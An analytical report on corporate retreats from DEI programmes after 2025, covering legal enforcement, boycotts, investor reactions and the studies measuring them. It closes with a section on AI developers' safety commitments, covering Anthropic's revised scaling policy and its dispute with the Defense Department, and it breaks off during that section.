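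Whistleblowers have a strong incentive to bring these cases. Tim Booher, a former Lockheed vice-president, will receive $4.4 million, according to Boston 25 News' *Lockheed Martin to pay $29.5 million to settle federal claims*. More than 1,000 employees will share the $7.5 million, an average of less than $7,500. An outside advocacy group, the American Alliance for Equal Rights, brought the Deloitte case and received 20% of the recovery (O’Melveny), or about $4.3 million. A company can therefore face a suit even if none of its staff complains.

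A company pays a penalty for past conduct whether or not it reverses, so in the model of audiences described earlier that penalty adds nothing to the gain from reversing. The threat of penalties adds to the gain only where reversing can still reduce them, by earning credit for cooperation, ending new false certifications, and perhaps making an investigation less likely. Fines of this size are also small for companies as large as IBM and Lockheed. Losing eligibility for federal contracts would be far worse, and a company can reduce that risk by changing its programmes.

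The settlements cannot show how much companies reduced their legal risk by dropping their programmes. Prosecutors can bring a False Claims Act case only against a company with a federal contract, so they choose among contractors, including those that have retreated from their programmes. Apple and Costco publicly kept their programmes and are not among the companies that settled, but neither depends on federal work as Lockheed does. A proper test would compare investigation rates among contractors that kept their programmes and similar contractors that dropped them.

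### The employment commission and the states

The EEOC can act against companies that have no federal contracts. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, holds that an employer may not count race or sex in a candidate's favour, even to break a tie between equally qualified candidates. The commission's enforcement plan for 2025 to 2029 targets quotas, demographic goals and diversity statements, as well as mentoring, fellowships and on-the-job training that depend on a protected characteristic. Lucas has also publicly encouraged white male employees who think they have suffered discrimination to come forward.

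The commission's cases vary in strength. Planned Parenthood of Illinois paid $500,000 after the commission found reasonable cause to believe that it had separated staff by race in mandatory "affinity caucuses" and given Black employees time off that it denied to white ones. Few supporters of DEI would defend those practices. The suit against Coca-Cola Beverages Northeast concerns a two-day networking event, with paid time off work, to which the company invited only women. The company has asked the court to dismiss the suit. The commission is also asking a court to make Nike comply with a subpoena for workforce data and details of its programmes. It rescinded an earlier settlement agreement and asked for information going back to 2018, so even a company that had settled could not be sure that a matter was closed.

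States have put opposing pressures on companies over DEI. Katz and Braswell (2026) report in *The Deepening DEI Dilemma* that the attorneys general of Florida and Texas published legal opinions against DEI on January 19, 2026. Florida's attorney general concluded that many state laws requiring racial preferences were unconstitutional. His Texas counterpart argued that programmes that consider race or sex in employment or contracting also violate civil rights and securities laws. These opinions are not court rulings, but they indicate what the officials may sue over. In February 2025, by contrast, a coalition of 16 attorneys general had issued guidance saying that workplace DEI was lawful. A company that complies with a state's supplier diversity requirements can still face a federal case, as Verizon found in California.

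### The law firms that fought

Law firms offer a comparison because some resisted openly. Trump acted against several large firms by name in 2025, and his options included revoking their lawyers' security clearances. Nine major firms made agreements with him. Others sued and won, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Despite Trump’s pressure, companies that maintained their DEI programs did just fine*.

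The firms may have lost business because of the agreements. The column, which argues strongly for resistance, cites a Wall Street Journal survey that found some of the nine had lost major clients or prominent lawyers. But partners change firms every year, and the column gives no figures for the firms that sued, so it is hard to tell how many of these losses the agreements caused.

These victories are only a partial guide for companies. A law firm that the president has punished by name can challenge a specific government act, and its partners are litigators. A contractor under investigation for false certification has no comparable act to challenge, and must either produce documents for months or settle. But Jacob Grumbach, a public policy scholar at Berkeley, told the newspaper that law firms and universities are probably more vulnerable than large corporations, because the executive branch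 can hurt them faster. If the more vulnerable organisations could resist and win, some companies may have given in too easily.

### Whether the law or political favour had changed

Companies usually said that the law had changed, but statements by Lucas and Abelson imply that the rules on what employers may do had changed much less than the government's willingness to enforce them. When Lucas announced the Lockheed settlement, she said that Title VII protects every worker from racial discrimination and that this protection does not yield to diversity initiatives (FOX 4 News' *Lockheed Martin agrees to pay $29.5 million*). If she is right, restricted fellowships and race-based bonuses were already illegal in 2020, when many companies expanded them. Abelson likewise held that Executive Order 14398 prohibits only what was already illegal.

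In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, removing an extra hurdle that some appeals courts had placed before members of majority groups who sued for discrimination. Such suits are now easier to bring in those parts of the country. But the ruling did not make any lawful programme unlawful, and it came after Walmart, McDonald's, Meta and most of the other best-known reversals. Employers can still win such suits. In August 2026 a federal court in Illinois ruled for the railway Norfolk Southern against a white man who had missed a promotion, because the company's interviewers had asked every candidate the same questions and kept notes.

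The Lockheed case suggests how much enforcement depended on who held office. Booher described his allegations to Lucas in July 2024, when she was a commissioner but not yet chair, and Lucas filed a formal charge against the company in 2025. The alleged facts and the statute were the same in both years. The commission may have needed the time to check his account, but the change of administration explains the delay at least as well. Officials also did not always distinguish illegal programmes from legal ones. Harmeet Dhillon, who runs the Justice Department's civil rights division and signed the PayPal agreement, said at a 2025 hearing, "Either DEI will end on its own or we will kill it."

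Fear of litigation fits companies' decisions to drop hiring goals and diversity bonuses. It explains less well why they stopped sponsoring Pride events or answering the Human Rights Campaign's questionnaire, which no anti-discrimination law forbids. Still, a cautious lawyer might recommend deleting lawful statements too. The National Law Review warns that if a mentoring scheme's stated purpose is to advance underrepresented groups, an opponent can cite that wording as evidence that sex influenced who was admitted. Political hostility also raises legal risk directly, because officials decide whom to investigate. For a federal contractor, fear of litigation and political pressure are almost impossible to separate. A retailer with few federal contracts faced less legal risk, and a wish for political favour or fear of customers probably mattered more.

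Fairfax and Martinez (2026), in *The Miscalculation of Corporate DEI Risk*, argue that many companies misjudged the risks of both expanding and cutting DEI. Directors have a legal duty to identify and monitor serious risks to the company, but they contend that boards expanded DEI in 2020 and cut it in 2025 in response to political pressure, without weighing the consequences of either. They argue that retreat creates its own risks, though they do not say that every company should have kept its programmes. Employees can bring traditional discrimination claims, investors can allege that earlier statements misled them, and the government can still pursue a company for past conduct. IBM's settlement, three months after the paper, supports the last point.

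Fairfax and Martinez's evidence on investors is weaker. They cite the litigation against Wells Fargo, where shareholders alleged that the bank had advertised its diversity efforts while conducting sham interviews. That complaint was about a promise the bank was still making but allegedly breaking, whereas a company that openly reverses its commitments stops making the promise. They also infer from the lack of public discussion that boards did not analyse the risk properly. But lawyers usually carry out such reviews in confidence, so outsiders might be unable to tell whether a board had studied the question carefully or panicked.

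Companies may also have overestimated the threat. Grumbach and Hanna Folsz of Stanford found that the administration had rarely followed through against companies that kept their programmes. A director deciding in early 2025 could not have known that, and the first False Claims Act settlement was still more than a year away. David Glasgow of the Meltzer Center told HR Brew that the vague threat of an order against "illegal DEI" was enough to scare many companies. The danger to federal contractors proved real but limited, while companies without federal contracts may have given up lawful programmes to avoid a case the government was unlikely to bring.

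## How customers, employees and investors responded

A company considering a reversal in early 2025 had to guess how many customers would shop elsewhere, how many employees would resign and how many investors would sell their shares. None of these groups could hold up a merger or cancel a federal contract. Researchers have since learned a fair amount about how investors responded, less about customers and very little about employees.

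### Target and Costco

On January 24, 2025, four days after Trump's first order on DEI, Target announced that it was ending its three-year DEI goals and withdrawing from all outside diversity surveys. Target was exposed to a backlash because its head office is in Minneapolis, where George Floyd died, and it had publicised its racial equity commitments heavily after 2020. Black churches and liberal activists organised a boycott that began as a protest for Black History Month in February and, according to HR Dive, lasted about a year. The Strategic Management Society reported that Target lost 10% of its store traffic that February.

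In the quarter from February to early May, sales at Target's established stores were 5.7% lower than a year before. Online sales grew, so the fall across the whole business was smaller, at about 3.8%. Brian Cornell, then the chief executive, blamed it partly on "the reaction to the updates we shared" in January, the Los Angeles Times reported. The updates were his own decision, so he had little reason to invent this effect. His remark is decent evidence that the boycott hurt sales, but it doesn't show by how much.

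Target's weak sales also had other causes. Trump announced broad tariffs in early April, in the middle of the quarter, when shoppers were already worried about prices. Target sells a lot of clothing and household goods, which people can put off buying. Isolating the boycott's effect would require comparing Target with a retailer that faced the same tariffs and similarly worried customers but no boycott.

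Costco, which publicly defended its DEI programmes, is the usual example of a company that gained by keeping them. Jacob Grumbach of Berkeley told HRD in *Turns out, keeping DEI didn't cost companies a thing* that spending shifted from Target to Costco. But Costco sells more groceries, which people keep buying in hard times, and its members have a reason to return because they have paid an annual fee. Some of the gap between the two companies would probably have opened without a boycott.

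Walmart is in some ways a better comparison. It also sells groceries, but it had dropped many of the same diversity commitments as Target two months earlier, and the boycott still concentrated on Target. If customers had been punishing companies simply for reversing their commitments, Walmart should have suffered about as much. Grumbach attributes the difference to Target ending its programmes "in a very public way". Target's customers may also have believed its earlier promises more than Walmart's customers believed Walmart's.

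Accounts conflict on how the boycott affected Target's shares. The Emancipator (2026) wrote that it made the stock plummet and that Cornell stepped down amid the backlash. Grumbach and Folsz found no lasting difference between Target's and Costco's stock performance, presumably after adjusting for each stock's normal movements. Cornell had run Target since 2014, so he might have left around then anyway.

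### Bud Light and Cracker Barrel

In 2023, conservatives objected to Target's Pride merchandise and falsely claimed that the company sold "tuck-friendly" swimwear for children, according to Metro Weekly's *Keeping DEI Policies Didn't Hurt Companies, Study Finds* (2026). Target had therefore already faced conservative shoppers' anger before it retreated from its diversity commitments in 2025, a decision that then angered liberal shoppers.

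The Bud Light boycott frightened executives most. In spring 2023 the beer brand ran a small social media promotion with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer. Conservatives launched a boycott, some bars stopped serving products from Bud Light's parent company, and US sales and the parent's share price fell sharply. CBS News' *DEI policies brought no financial penalty for companies that kept them* describes the fall in shares as temporary. Grumbach calls the boycott the one right-wing boycott that really damaged a company's profits and market share, and says other attempts failed.

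Beer is easy to boycott because a drinker can order a different light lager at the same price, and his friends see him do it. Few products have both features. An iPhone owner who dislikes Apple's hiring policy would have to replace the phone and much of what is on it, and other people would be unlikely to notice.

Cracker Barrel, a restaurant chain with a traditional country image, is a limited example of customers responding to DEI policy because the dispute centred on a logo. The chain had already angered some long-standing customers by acknowledging Pride Month when it redesigned its logo in August 2025, and critics treated the new design as part of a "woke" turn. By mid-September its shares had fallen nearly 16%, fewer people were eating there, and it had reversed the redesign, according to *Berkeley set out to defend DEI — and found no financial upside* (2026), an opinion article in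 The Blaze by Dustin DeVito of 1792 Exchange. DeVito concedes that a logo dispute "is not a controlled test of DEI policy". Cracker Barrel's chief executive, Julie Felss Masino, whose remark "I feel like I've been fired by America" opens *Reexamining the Business and Legal Cases for Corporate DEI*, kept her job in a shareholder vote.

Both boycotts were responses to something the company had just done in public, an advertisement in one case and a logo in the other, rather than to a hiring goal or mentoring scheme that had run quietly for years. They are therefore better evidence that attracting public attention is risky than that having DEI programmes is. A company can also attract that attention by reversing its commitments publicly, as Target did.

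### Why the surveys disagree

Polls have given mixed results. Caliber, a firm that tracks corporate reputations, found that 36% of Americans trusted companies more for cutting DEI. In a March 2025 survey by Ad Age and The Harris Poll, 19% of consumers, and 40% of those in Generation Z, said they had stopped buying brands that reversed or contradicted their DEI efforts, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers reassess shopping habits as brands deliver muted DEI campaigns* (2025). About six in ten Americans told Gallup and Bentley University in 2025 that businesses with a diverse workforce are more profitable and more innovative.

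These results are compatible because they measure different things. A person can think diverse firms are more innovative, distrust programmes labelled DEI, and keep buying the same brands. A one-sided figure such as Caliber's also means little without the number of people who trusted the companies less.

Dave Albert of Collage Group, a market research company, wrote in *The state of diversity, equity and inclusion* that the answers to its February 2025 survey were "clear" and that Black, Hispanic and LGBTQ+ consumers especially were changing how they spent. Collage sells research on these consumers to brands, so it benefits if brands worry about them. The survey may still be right, but its findings would be more convincing if an independent survey agreed.

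Survey answers also overstate what people do. If 19% of Target's shoppers had stopped buying there, and they had spent as much as the others, its sales would have fallen by about 19%. Its store sales fell 5.7%, less than a third of that, even if the boycott caused the whole drop. The comparison is rough, because the survey asked about brands in general and a respondent might have given up only one minor product. But it is easy to tell a pollster that one has stopped shopping somewhere, and respondents may be reporting how they feel about the company more than what they buy.

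Changes in customers' behaviour also fade. Hou and Poliquin studied store visits after chief executives spoke out on guns, another subject that divides Americans by party, and found that visits fell only briefly. To last, a boycott needs organisers who keep reminding people, and the boycott of Target lasted because churches did this week after week.

### What happens when a brand takes it back

Experiments can separate the effect of a reversal from other factors, such as tariffs or a company's logo. After noticing that brands were taking public stands and then retracting them under online backlash, marketing scholars Tyler Milfeld, Courtney Peters and Jennifer Tatara compared four ways a brand under attack might respond: retracting its support for the cause, reaffirming it, taking responsibility, or staying silent. Retraction made the brand look more hypocritical and did not win over the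 people who had originally opposed the stand.

In the model of audiences, the retailer with many conservative customers gained 7.5 from them by dropping its commitment. If the reversal does not win over opponents, the policy reaction is close to zero, and the retailer loses 2.5 with those customers for breaking its word. Tractor Supply's decision would then look like a mistake, unless its customers differed from the people in the experiments.

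Conservatives and liberals may well have responded differently. Other research, which combined an experiment with data collected from the web, found that shoppers responded negatively overall to companies ending DEI, but that conservatives responded more favourably than liberals. The studies may disagree because conservatives give a company more credit for a change it seems to have chosen than for one it made under pressure. Participants who read about a fictitious brand also have no history with it, whereas a farmer who has shopped at Tractor Supply for twenty years may be glad of a reason to forgive it.

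Qin, Luo and Schifeling found that even a company that says nothing can provoke a backlash on a very prominent issue, according to a summary by the Strategic Management Society. A company that keeps its programmes but stops talking about them, as many did, may avoid the charge of hypocrisy, but it also gives its supporters no public position to be loyal to.

### Employees

Nobody has yet published a good estimate of how many people left a company, or declined to join one, because it dropped DEI. The existing evidence is about related questions.

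In four experiments, researchers showed 1,375 Black Americans organisations that had displayed a diversity statement two years earlier. Some had kept the statement, and others had since removed it or watered it down. Participants thought the organisations that had removed or weakened their statements were less sincere about avoiding prejudice, and expected to feel less at home there. These differences persisted even when the researchers reminded participants of state laws against DEI or told them that many other organisations were doing the same. However, the participants were judging organisations on paper. Existing employees may respond differently because they also have a salary, colleagues and a mortgage to consider.

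*The Limited Corporate Response to DEI Controversies* (Larcker, McClure and colleagues, 2025) followed US public companies that had attracted bad publicity between 2008 and 2022, mostly over discrimination or unequal treatment at work. It used online profiles and CVs to estimate the make-up of each workforce, counting anyone female or non-white as diverse. On this broad definition, about 59% of new hires were diverse before a controversy. The share rose by about 0.8 percentage points afterwards, almost entirely in junior jobs and in support functions such as administration.

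The share of diverse people among those who left rose by almost as much, so the workforce hardly changed. Larcker and colleagues take this as a sign that the companies struggled to keep such employees, which fits surveys in which people say they are more likely to quit after seeing discrimination. The rise is also partly mechanical, because a company that hires more women into junior jobs will soon have more women leaving them. The episode that should have driven employees out most strongly produced changes of under a percentage point, so deleting a paragraph from an annual report would presumably have a smaller effect.

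*Disagreeing on DEI* (Briscoe-Tran and Siegel, 2025) cites a finding by Edmans, Flammer and Glossner (2023) that companies whose employees thought well of their DEI went on to report better accounting performance. The 2023 study also found that these companies tended to be small, growing and financially strong, which makes it easier to keep employees happy. We therefore can't tell from this correlation whether dropping the programmes would make results worse.

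Better evidence may be slow to arrive. The EEOC has moved to end the rule requiring employers to report the race and sex of their workers to the government, and several companies have stopped publishing these figures. Researchers will have to rely more on online profiles, which cover office workers better than warehouse staff.

### Votes at annual meetings

Investors can express a view by voting or by trading, and the votes look overwhelming. In the 2025 season of annual meetings, conservative groups put resolutions against DEI to shareholders at 38 companies in the S&P 500. Every board opposed the resolution, and every resolution failed, by an average margin of 98%. Supporters of DEI counted fewer companies but described the same pattern. Behar (2025), who runs As You Sow, a non-profit that campaigns on corporate responsibility, wrote at the start of July of near-unanimous votes at more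 than 20 companies. An opinion article in Fortune (2025) a month later put the number at 32. *Shareholders reject anti-DEI push as investors defend diverse workplaces* (Carrillo, 2026) reported that shareholders were still rejecting such proposals in June 2026.

The *Fortune* article overstates the case when it calls these votes the clearest proof that investors remain committed to DEI. The companies it lists where the proposals failed include Walmart, Amazon and Goldman Sachs, which had all cut back on DEI by then. Shareholders who voted down an anti-DEI proposal at Walmart were not asking it to restore its racial equity centre. Large asset managers usually follow the board's advice on such proposals, and the 98% vote looks like deference to management, since no question about DEI itself would get that much agreement from any large group of Americans.

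The votes show that the activists had no serious support among shareholders, so a board that dropped its programmes in 2025 could not plausibly claim that investors had forced it to.

### Grumbach and Folsz on returns and revenue

*Markets Do Not Punish Firms for Maintaining DEI*, which Grumbach and Folsz published through Berkeley's Democracy Policy Lab on August 14, 2026, is the most direct test of whether companies benefited financially from reversing their diversity commitments. It examines whether S&P 500 companies that kept DEI after Executive Order 14173 did worse than the rest.

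Grumbach and Folsz first had to decide which companies had kept DEI. Grumbach told HR Dive that executives sometimes contradicted themselves, and that a company might simply rename its programme "operational success". The pair therefore classified companies in four separate ways, using executives' statements, descriptions in 10-K filings, shareholder votes on DEI proposals, and entries in DEI Watch, a corporate accountability database. According to The Emancipator, 395 of the 500 companies had some form of DEI in 2024, and 215 had programmes with real rules and procedures. After the order, Grumbach and Folsz counted only 54 that had kept their programmes.

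They then compared abnormal returns, meaning the difference between a share's actual return and the return expected given the market and the performance of similar companies. If retailers' shares fall 5% on average in a month and one retailer's shares fall 6%, that retailer's abnormal return is −1%. The adjustment matters because the companies that kept DEI include large technology firms such as Microsoft and Apple, whose shares might have done well for reasons unrelated to diversity.

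The study found no difference in performance between companies that kept their diversity programmes and those that did not. ESG Dive quotes the paper as calling the two groups' stock performance "indistinguishable", although some analyses showed slightly stronger returns for the companies that kept their programmes. *Pro-DEI Companies Are Are Doing Just Fine According To New Study* (Hill, 2026) reports that this advantage appeared in the days just after the orders. The average effect on revenue across all versions of the analysis was 0.00. HR Dive overstates these results when it says that the companies that kept their programmes "outperformed" the others.

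In early 2025, Apple's shareholders rejected an anti-DEI resolution, and Trump attacked the company by name on his social network. The share price slipped a little that day and soon recovered. Grumbach likes this example because Trump's attack ensured that investors knew Apple was out of step with him. But shortly before the vote, Apple had announced that it would invest $500 billion in the United States over four years, which may have reassured investors that it would stay on reasonable terms with the White House whatever it did about diversity.

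Grumbach concludes that large companies have the leeway to resist, and that many "folded under pressure for no financial gain". DeVito accepts the numbers but argues that if keeping DEI did not hurt companies, dropping it did not hurt them either, and that advocates who had long promised that diversity raises profits should explain why those profits have not appeared. He also points out that the paper calls the administration a "regime", and suspects that the researchers wanted a particular answer. That suspicion has little force, since the same data would give the same averages whatever the researchers' politics. His argument about profits is fair. Grumbach himself told CBS News that DEI programmes "don't always have that much depth to them", which is one reason keeping or dropping them might not affect a company much.

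### How much a finding of no difference proves

Only 54 companies kept DEI, so a real difference in returns could easily go unnoticed. If chance events move a typical large share by about 25 percentage points a year relative to its peers (a rough figure for illustration), and if Grumbach and Folsz compared the 54 with the other 341 companies that had DEI in 2024, the gap between the two averages would have a standard error of about 3.7 points. A gap of up to seven points in either direction could easily be chance, and a true gap of three or four points would usually go undetected, even though four points is $4 billion for a company worth $100 billion.

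Short periods are more informative because less happens by chance. Over five trading days, the same assumptions give a margin of about one point either way. Grumbach and Folsz can therefore rule out a large immediate penalty for keeping DEI, but not a slow one of a few per cent a year. Their revenue result is more reassuring because revenue is less erratic than share prices. But 0.00 is an average of many estimates, and positive and negative ones can cancel out.

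Another problem is how companies are classified. Only 54 of 395 companies count as having kept DEI, yet only 34% of employees in the Catalyst survey said their organisation had reduced its efforts. Many of the other 341 must have kept most of the work and stopped mentioning it. David Glasgow of the Meltzer Center calls this group the "messy middle", Hill reports. If two-thirds of the 341 had changed little, the comparison would show only a third of any effect of dropping DEI. The 341 also include companies that never had programmes to reverse, according to HR Brew. Shareholder votes alone would be a poor guide to which companies kept DEI, since Walmart's shareholders rejected an anti-DEI resolution just as Apple's did.

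The main problem with comparing companies that kept DEI with those that dropped it is that they chose their own policies. Grumbach suggested to Metro Weekly that companies that kept DEI may have calculated that they could withstand the backlash, and that Apple was better placed to do so than Tractor Supply. Suppose Apple would lose 3% of its value by dropping DEI and Tractor Supply would lose 3% by keeping it. If Apple keeps it and Tractor Supply drops it, neither loses anything, and a researcher who compares them finds no difference, even though both would have lost 3% had they swapped policies. Adjusting for size and industry does not solve this, because two retailers of the same size can have customers with opposite politics.

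The result supports a narrower claim than Grumbach's advice that "you don't need to comply in advance". It suggests that companies on both sides mostly judged their position sensibly, or that the choice mattered little. It doesn't show what would have happened to Tractor Supply if it had ignored Robby Starbuck. It does count against the fear that any large company that defied Trump's order would suffer badly, because 54 companies defied it and investors did not penalize them.

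Averages can also miss large gains at a few companies. If five of the 341 companies had each gained 10% in value because their reversals sped up FCC approval of a merger, the group's average would have risen by only 0.15 percentage points, too little to show up in the comparison. Averages can also miss punishment that falls on a few companies. Grumbach and Folsz found little retaliation, but they published before Deloitte, Accenture and Lockheed Martin settled.

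### Florida's law as a test

To avoid the problem of self-selection, Briscoe-Tran and Siegel studied Florida companies facing a change they had not chosen. On December 15, 2021, Governor Ron DeSantis announced the Stop WOKE Act, which would bar employers from requiring staff to attend training that promoted certain ideas about race and sex. Similar state laws had covered only schools and other public bodies, so the extension to private companies came as a surprise. Shares in Florida companies should have fallen relative to others if investors thought DEI valuable, and risen if they thought it wasteful.

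Briscoe-Tran and Siegel measured the abnormal returns of 4,172 listed companies from the day before the announcement to three days after it. Florida companies did worse by 0.4% to 1.2%, depending on the comparison group. At the upper end, this was a loss of about $65 million for the average listed company in the state.

| Companies compared with Florida's | Florida's return relative to theirs, in percentage points |
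|---|---|
| All other states | −1.23 |
| Other Republican states | −0.74 |
| Democratic states | −1.42 |
| Six nearby coastal states | −0.73 |
| Distant coastal states such as Oregon | −1.80 |

They read the pattern as a sign that investors expected other Republican states to copy the law. That expectation would have lowered share prices there too and narrowed the gap. The comparison with nearby states is the least reliable and loses statistical significance in some versions.

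In August 2022 a federal judge blocked the part of the law that dealt with workplace training, and shares in Florida companies rose 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points more than those of the other companies. This is the paper's best evidence that investors were reacting to DEI. The fall after the first announcement could also have reflected dislike of a governor willing to meddle in business, but the ruling removed only the restriction on training and left DeSantis in office and as willing to meddle as before. That makes it harder to explain both the fall and the recovery by anything other than DEI.

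The average does not show how sharply investors disagreed. Briscoe-Tran and Siegel estimated how much each company's investors cared about social issues from how well their other holdings scored on social measures. Shares in Florida companies fell where investors cared more than the median and rose, by a smaller amount, where they cared less. The investors who cared more also moved money out of Florida companies during 2021. They reacted most strongly in industries where an accounting standards body regards DEI as financially important, so they seem to have believed that it was good for business as well as right.

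The statistics deserve some caution because all the affected companies are in one state. Anything else that hit Florida that week would look like an effect of the law, and the usual tests overstate statistical significance when only one state is affected. For example, many of the world's large cruise lines have their headquarters in Florida, and the Omicron variant of COVID-19 was spreading in December 2021. Comparing companies within the same industry partly eases this concern, since it reduces the estimate only slightly, to 1.08 points.

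Under a legal ban, unlike a voluntary reversal, no company breaks a promise, so the investor reaction in Florida was to the policy alone, not to inconsistency. That reaction was around 1% of a company's value, which is about the smallest effect Grumbach and Folsz could have detected over five days. They found nothing like it in 2025. Investors may have become less supportive of DEI by then, or those who disliked the reversals may have been offset by others who were relieved that companies had avoided conflict with Trump. The companies that reversed voluntarily may also have been the ones whose investors cared least, as one would expect from the Florida results.

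Who is president may by itself change how DEI initiatives affect a company. The University of New Hampshire's *Research Finds DEI Initiatives During Certain Presidencies Can Affect Bottom Line* describes a study that compared the initiatives' effect on companies under Barack Obama and Donald Trump, chosen for their opposing politics. The researchers added that part of the effect might come from shareholders who thought the initiatives a poor use of limited money.

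### When the complaint is about conduct

Larcker and colleagues also looked at share prices after controversies. A company's shares fell about 0.7% more than expected in the days around the bad news. They then underperformed by roughly 3.5% a year in the working paper, or by 2% to 3% a year for up to four years in the researchers' summary for Harvard's corporate governance forum. Over four years, that adds up to roughly a tenth of the company's value, far more than anyone has found for dropping a DEI programme.

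Newspapers or regulators had accused these companies of treating women or minorities badly, but the companies had not reversed any commitments. Such accusations can lead to lawsuits and fines whatever a company has promised. A slow decline over several years may also have more to do with generally bad management, with the scandal as one symptom. The result is therefore a poor basis for predicting what happened to Meta or McDonald's. It suggests that investors respond much more to the behaviour itself than to statements about it.

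After a controversy, companies published more about diversity and were more likely to announce a diversity target, but those that did so hired no differently from those that did not. Investors were not much impressed by these announcements. Share prices fell and largely recovered only at companies that went on to hire more diverse employees, though companies healthy enough to be hiring might have recovered anyway.

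## What the federal government has rewarded and punished in AI developers

So far, the federal government has severely punished one AI developer for keeping a safety commitment, but there is no clear case of it rewarding a developer for breaking one. The administration seems like it would reward that, since it has wanted faster AI development with fewer rules since January 2025. The government also buys AI models and can restrict their export, and the president attacks companies by name.

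### The new policy and the order against "woke AI"

Soon after taking office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI oversight and told agencies to plan for lasting American dominance in AI. The result, America's AI Action Plan, came out in July 2025. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes it as a blueprint for accelerating innovation while reducing federal scrutiny. The plan recommended removing references to DEI from the government's voluntary guidance on managing AI risk.

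Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on the day the plan appeared. Agencies may buy a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) only if it is truthful and ideologically neutral, and the order names DEI as a main threat to both. A supplier that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model.

This order extended the campaign against DEI from companies' hiring to their products. It gave developers that had promised to reduce racial or sexual bias in their models a commercial reason to describe that work differently, much as public companies reworded their annual reports. The order covers only federal purchases, but a developer that sells the same model to everyone would probably change it for everyone. Outsiders know too little about how companies train their models to tell whether any developer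 has done this. The order concerns model outputs on contested subjects, and a developer could comply fully without weakening its safety testing.

### The promises made to Biden

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded leading AI companies to make voluntary commitments, such as testing their models for dangers before release and sharing information about risks. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep these commitments (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Inflection AI and Scale AI said yes, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements that did not answer the question, and IBM used its reply to criticise mandatory outside audits.

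In March 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that Anthropic had removed a list of the commitments from its website, including one on bias and discrimination research. Anthropic said it still held to the commitments and would add a section showing where its work matched them. By its own account, it had removed the wording but continued the work, as many companies did with DEI.

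Prem Trivedi of New America, a think tank, told FedScoop that the commitments had been broad and not "game-changing". Companies were already doing much of what they had promised, so keeping the promises required little change. Officials threatened investigations over DEI, but the new administration did not demand that companies renounce these commitments, which probably explains why few openly withdrew.

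### Anthropic's scaling policy, version 3.0

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a much firmer commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards if a model became capable of, for example, helping someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, defined the second and third in detail, and left the higher ones for later. In May 2025 it activated the third level, which included filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

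On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Landymore, in *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*, identifies the main loss as the promise to stop training a model, and refuse to deploy it, if the company could not guarantee adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves the most demanding safeguards to the second group. Anthropic also promised to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, on which it will grade itself, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts will review the risk reports in some circumstances.

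Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives three reasons for the change. First, Anthropic often could not tell from tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high. Second, one company might be unable to reach the higher levels alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Third, the policy cites an "anti-regulatory political climate". Anthropic had hoped that governments would be requiring similar safeguards of everyone by the time models became dangerous, but federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth.

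Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, put more weight on competitors. He told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if rivals were "blazing ahead" and denied that the company had made a U-turn.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, defended the change at greater length, speaking for himself. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Meeting the old requirements could then have meant pausing for years while some competitors took advantage. He also thought this prospect distorted the company's judgement, because everyone involved has a reason to find a model safe if finding it dangerous would trigger a ruinous pause. He had felt this pressure himself, though he thought Anthropic had resisted it.

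That argument partly supports the critics. Outsiders would most want a rule to bind a company that feels pressure to misjudge its own risks, and version 3.0 relieves the pressure by removing the consequence. Karnofsky answers that no one can yet write a rule precise enough to require a pause only when a pause would help, and that a company bound by a bad rule will comply only with its wording or abandon it. He accepts that nothing in the new policy forces a company to write good risk reports. Landymore objects that political climates change, and that Anthropic gave up the chance to lead by example.

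### Whether politics caused the change

The Defense Department's ultimatum to Anthropic over the military use of Claude cannot have produced version 3.0 of the company's scaling policy, although the policy came out the same day and Landymore suggests that the timing can't be overlooked. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, and Anthropic published a roadmap and a first risk report along with the policy. Defense officials were demanding different terms of use and are not known to have asked for a new scaling policy. Anthropic refused their demand two days later. Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned the new policy when they attacked the company that week, so if it was meant as a concession, Anthropic gained nothing from it.

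A subtler influence is more likely. February 2025 was also the first full month of Trump's second term, so Karnofsky's date does not rule out an effect of the election. But he says that the poor prospects for regulation were already well known by 2026 and that the change mainly corrected design flaws. The uncertain tests and the difficulty of guarding against hostile states would have existed under any president. Still, a government preparing binding rules for every developer would have made the old promise easier to keep, because a developer that paused would not have lost its market to rivals.

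In the model of audiences described earlier, keeping a commitment has no downside, which is a poor description of a promise to pause. Competition makes such a promise harder to keep every time a rival improves, even if no official rewards a reversal. The election affected Anthropic mostly by making it less likely that rules would hold its rivals back.

### The dispute over military use

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Claude's terms of use had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

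In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. He offered to help the department move to another supplier. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

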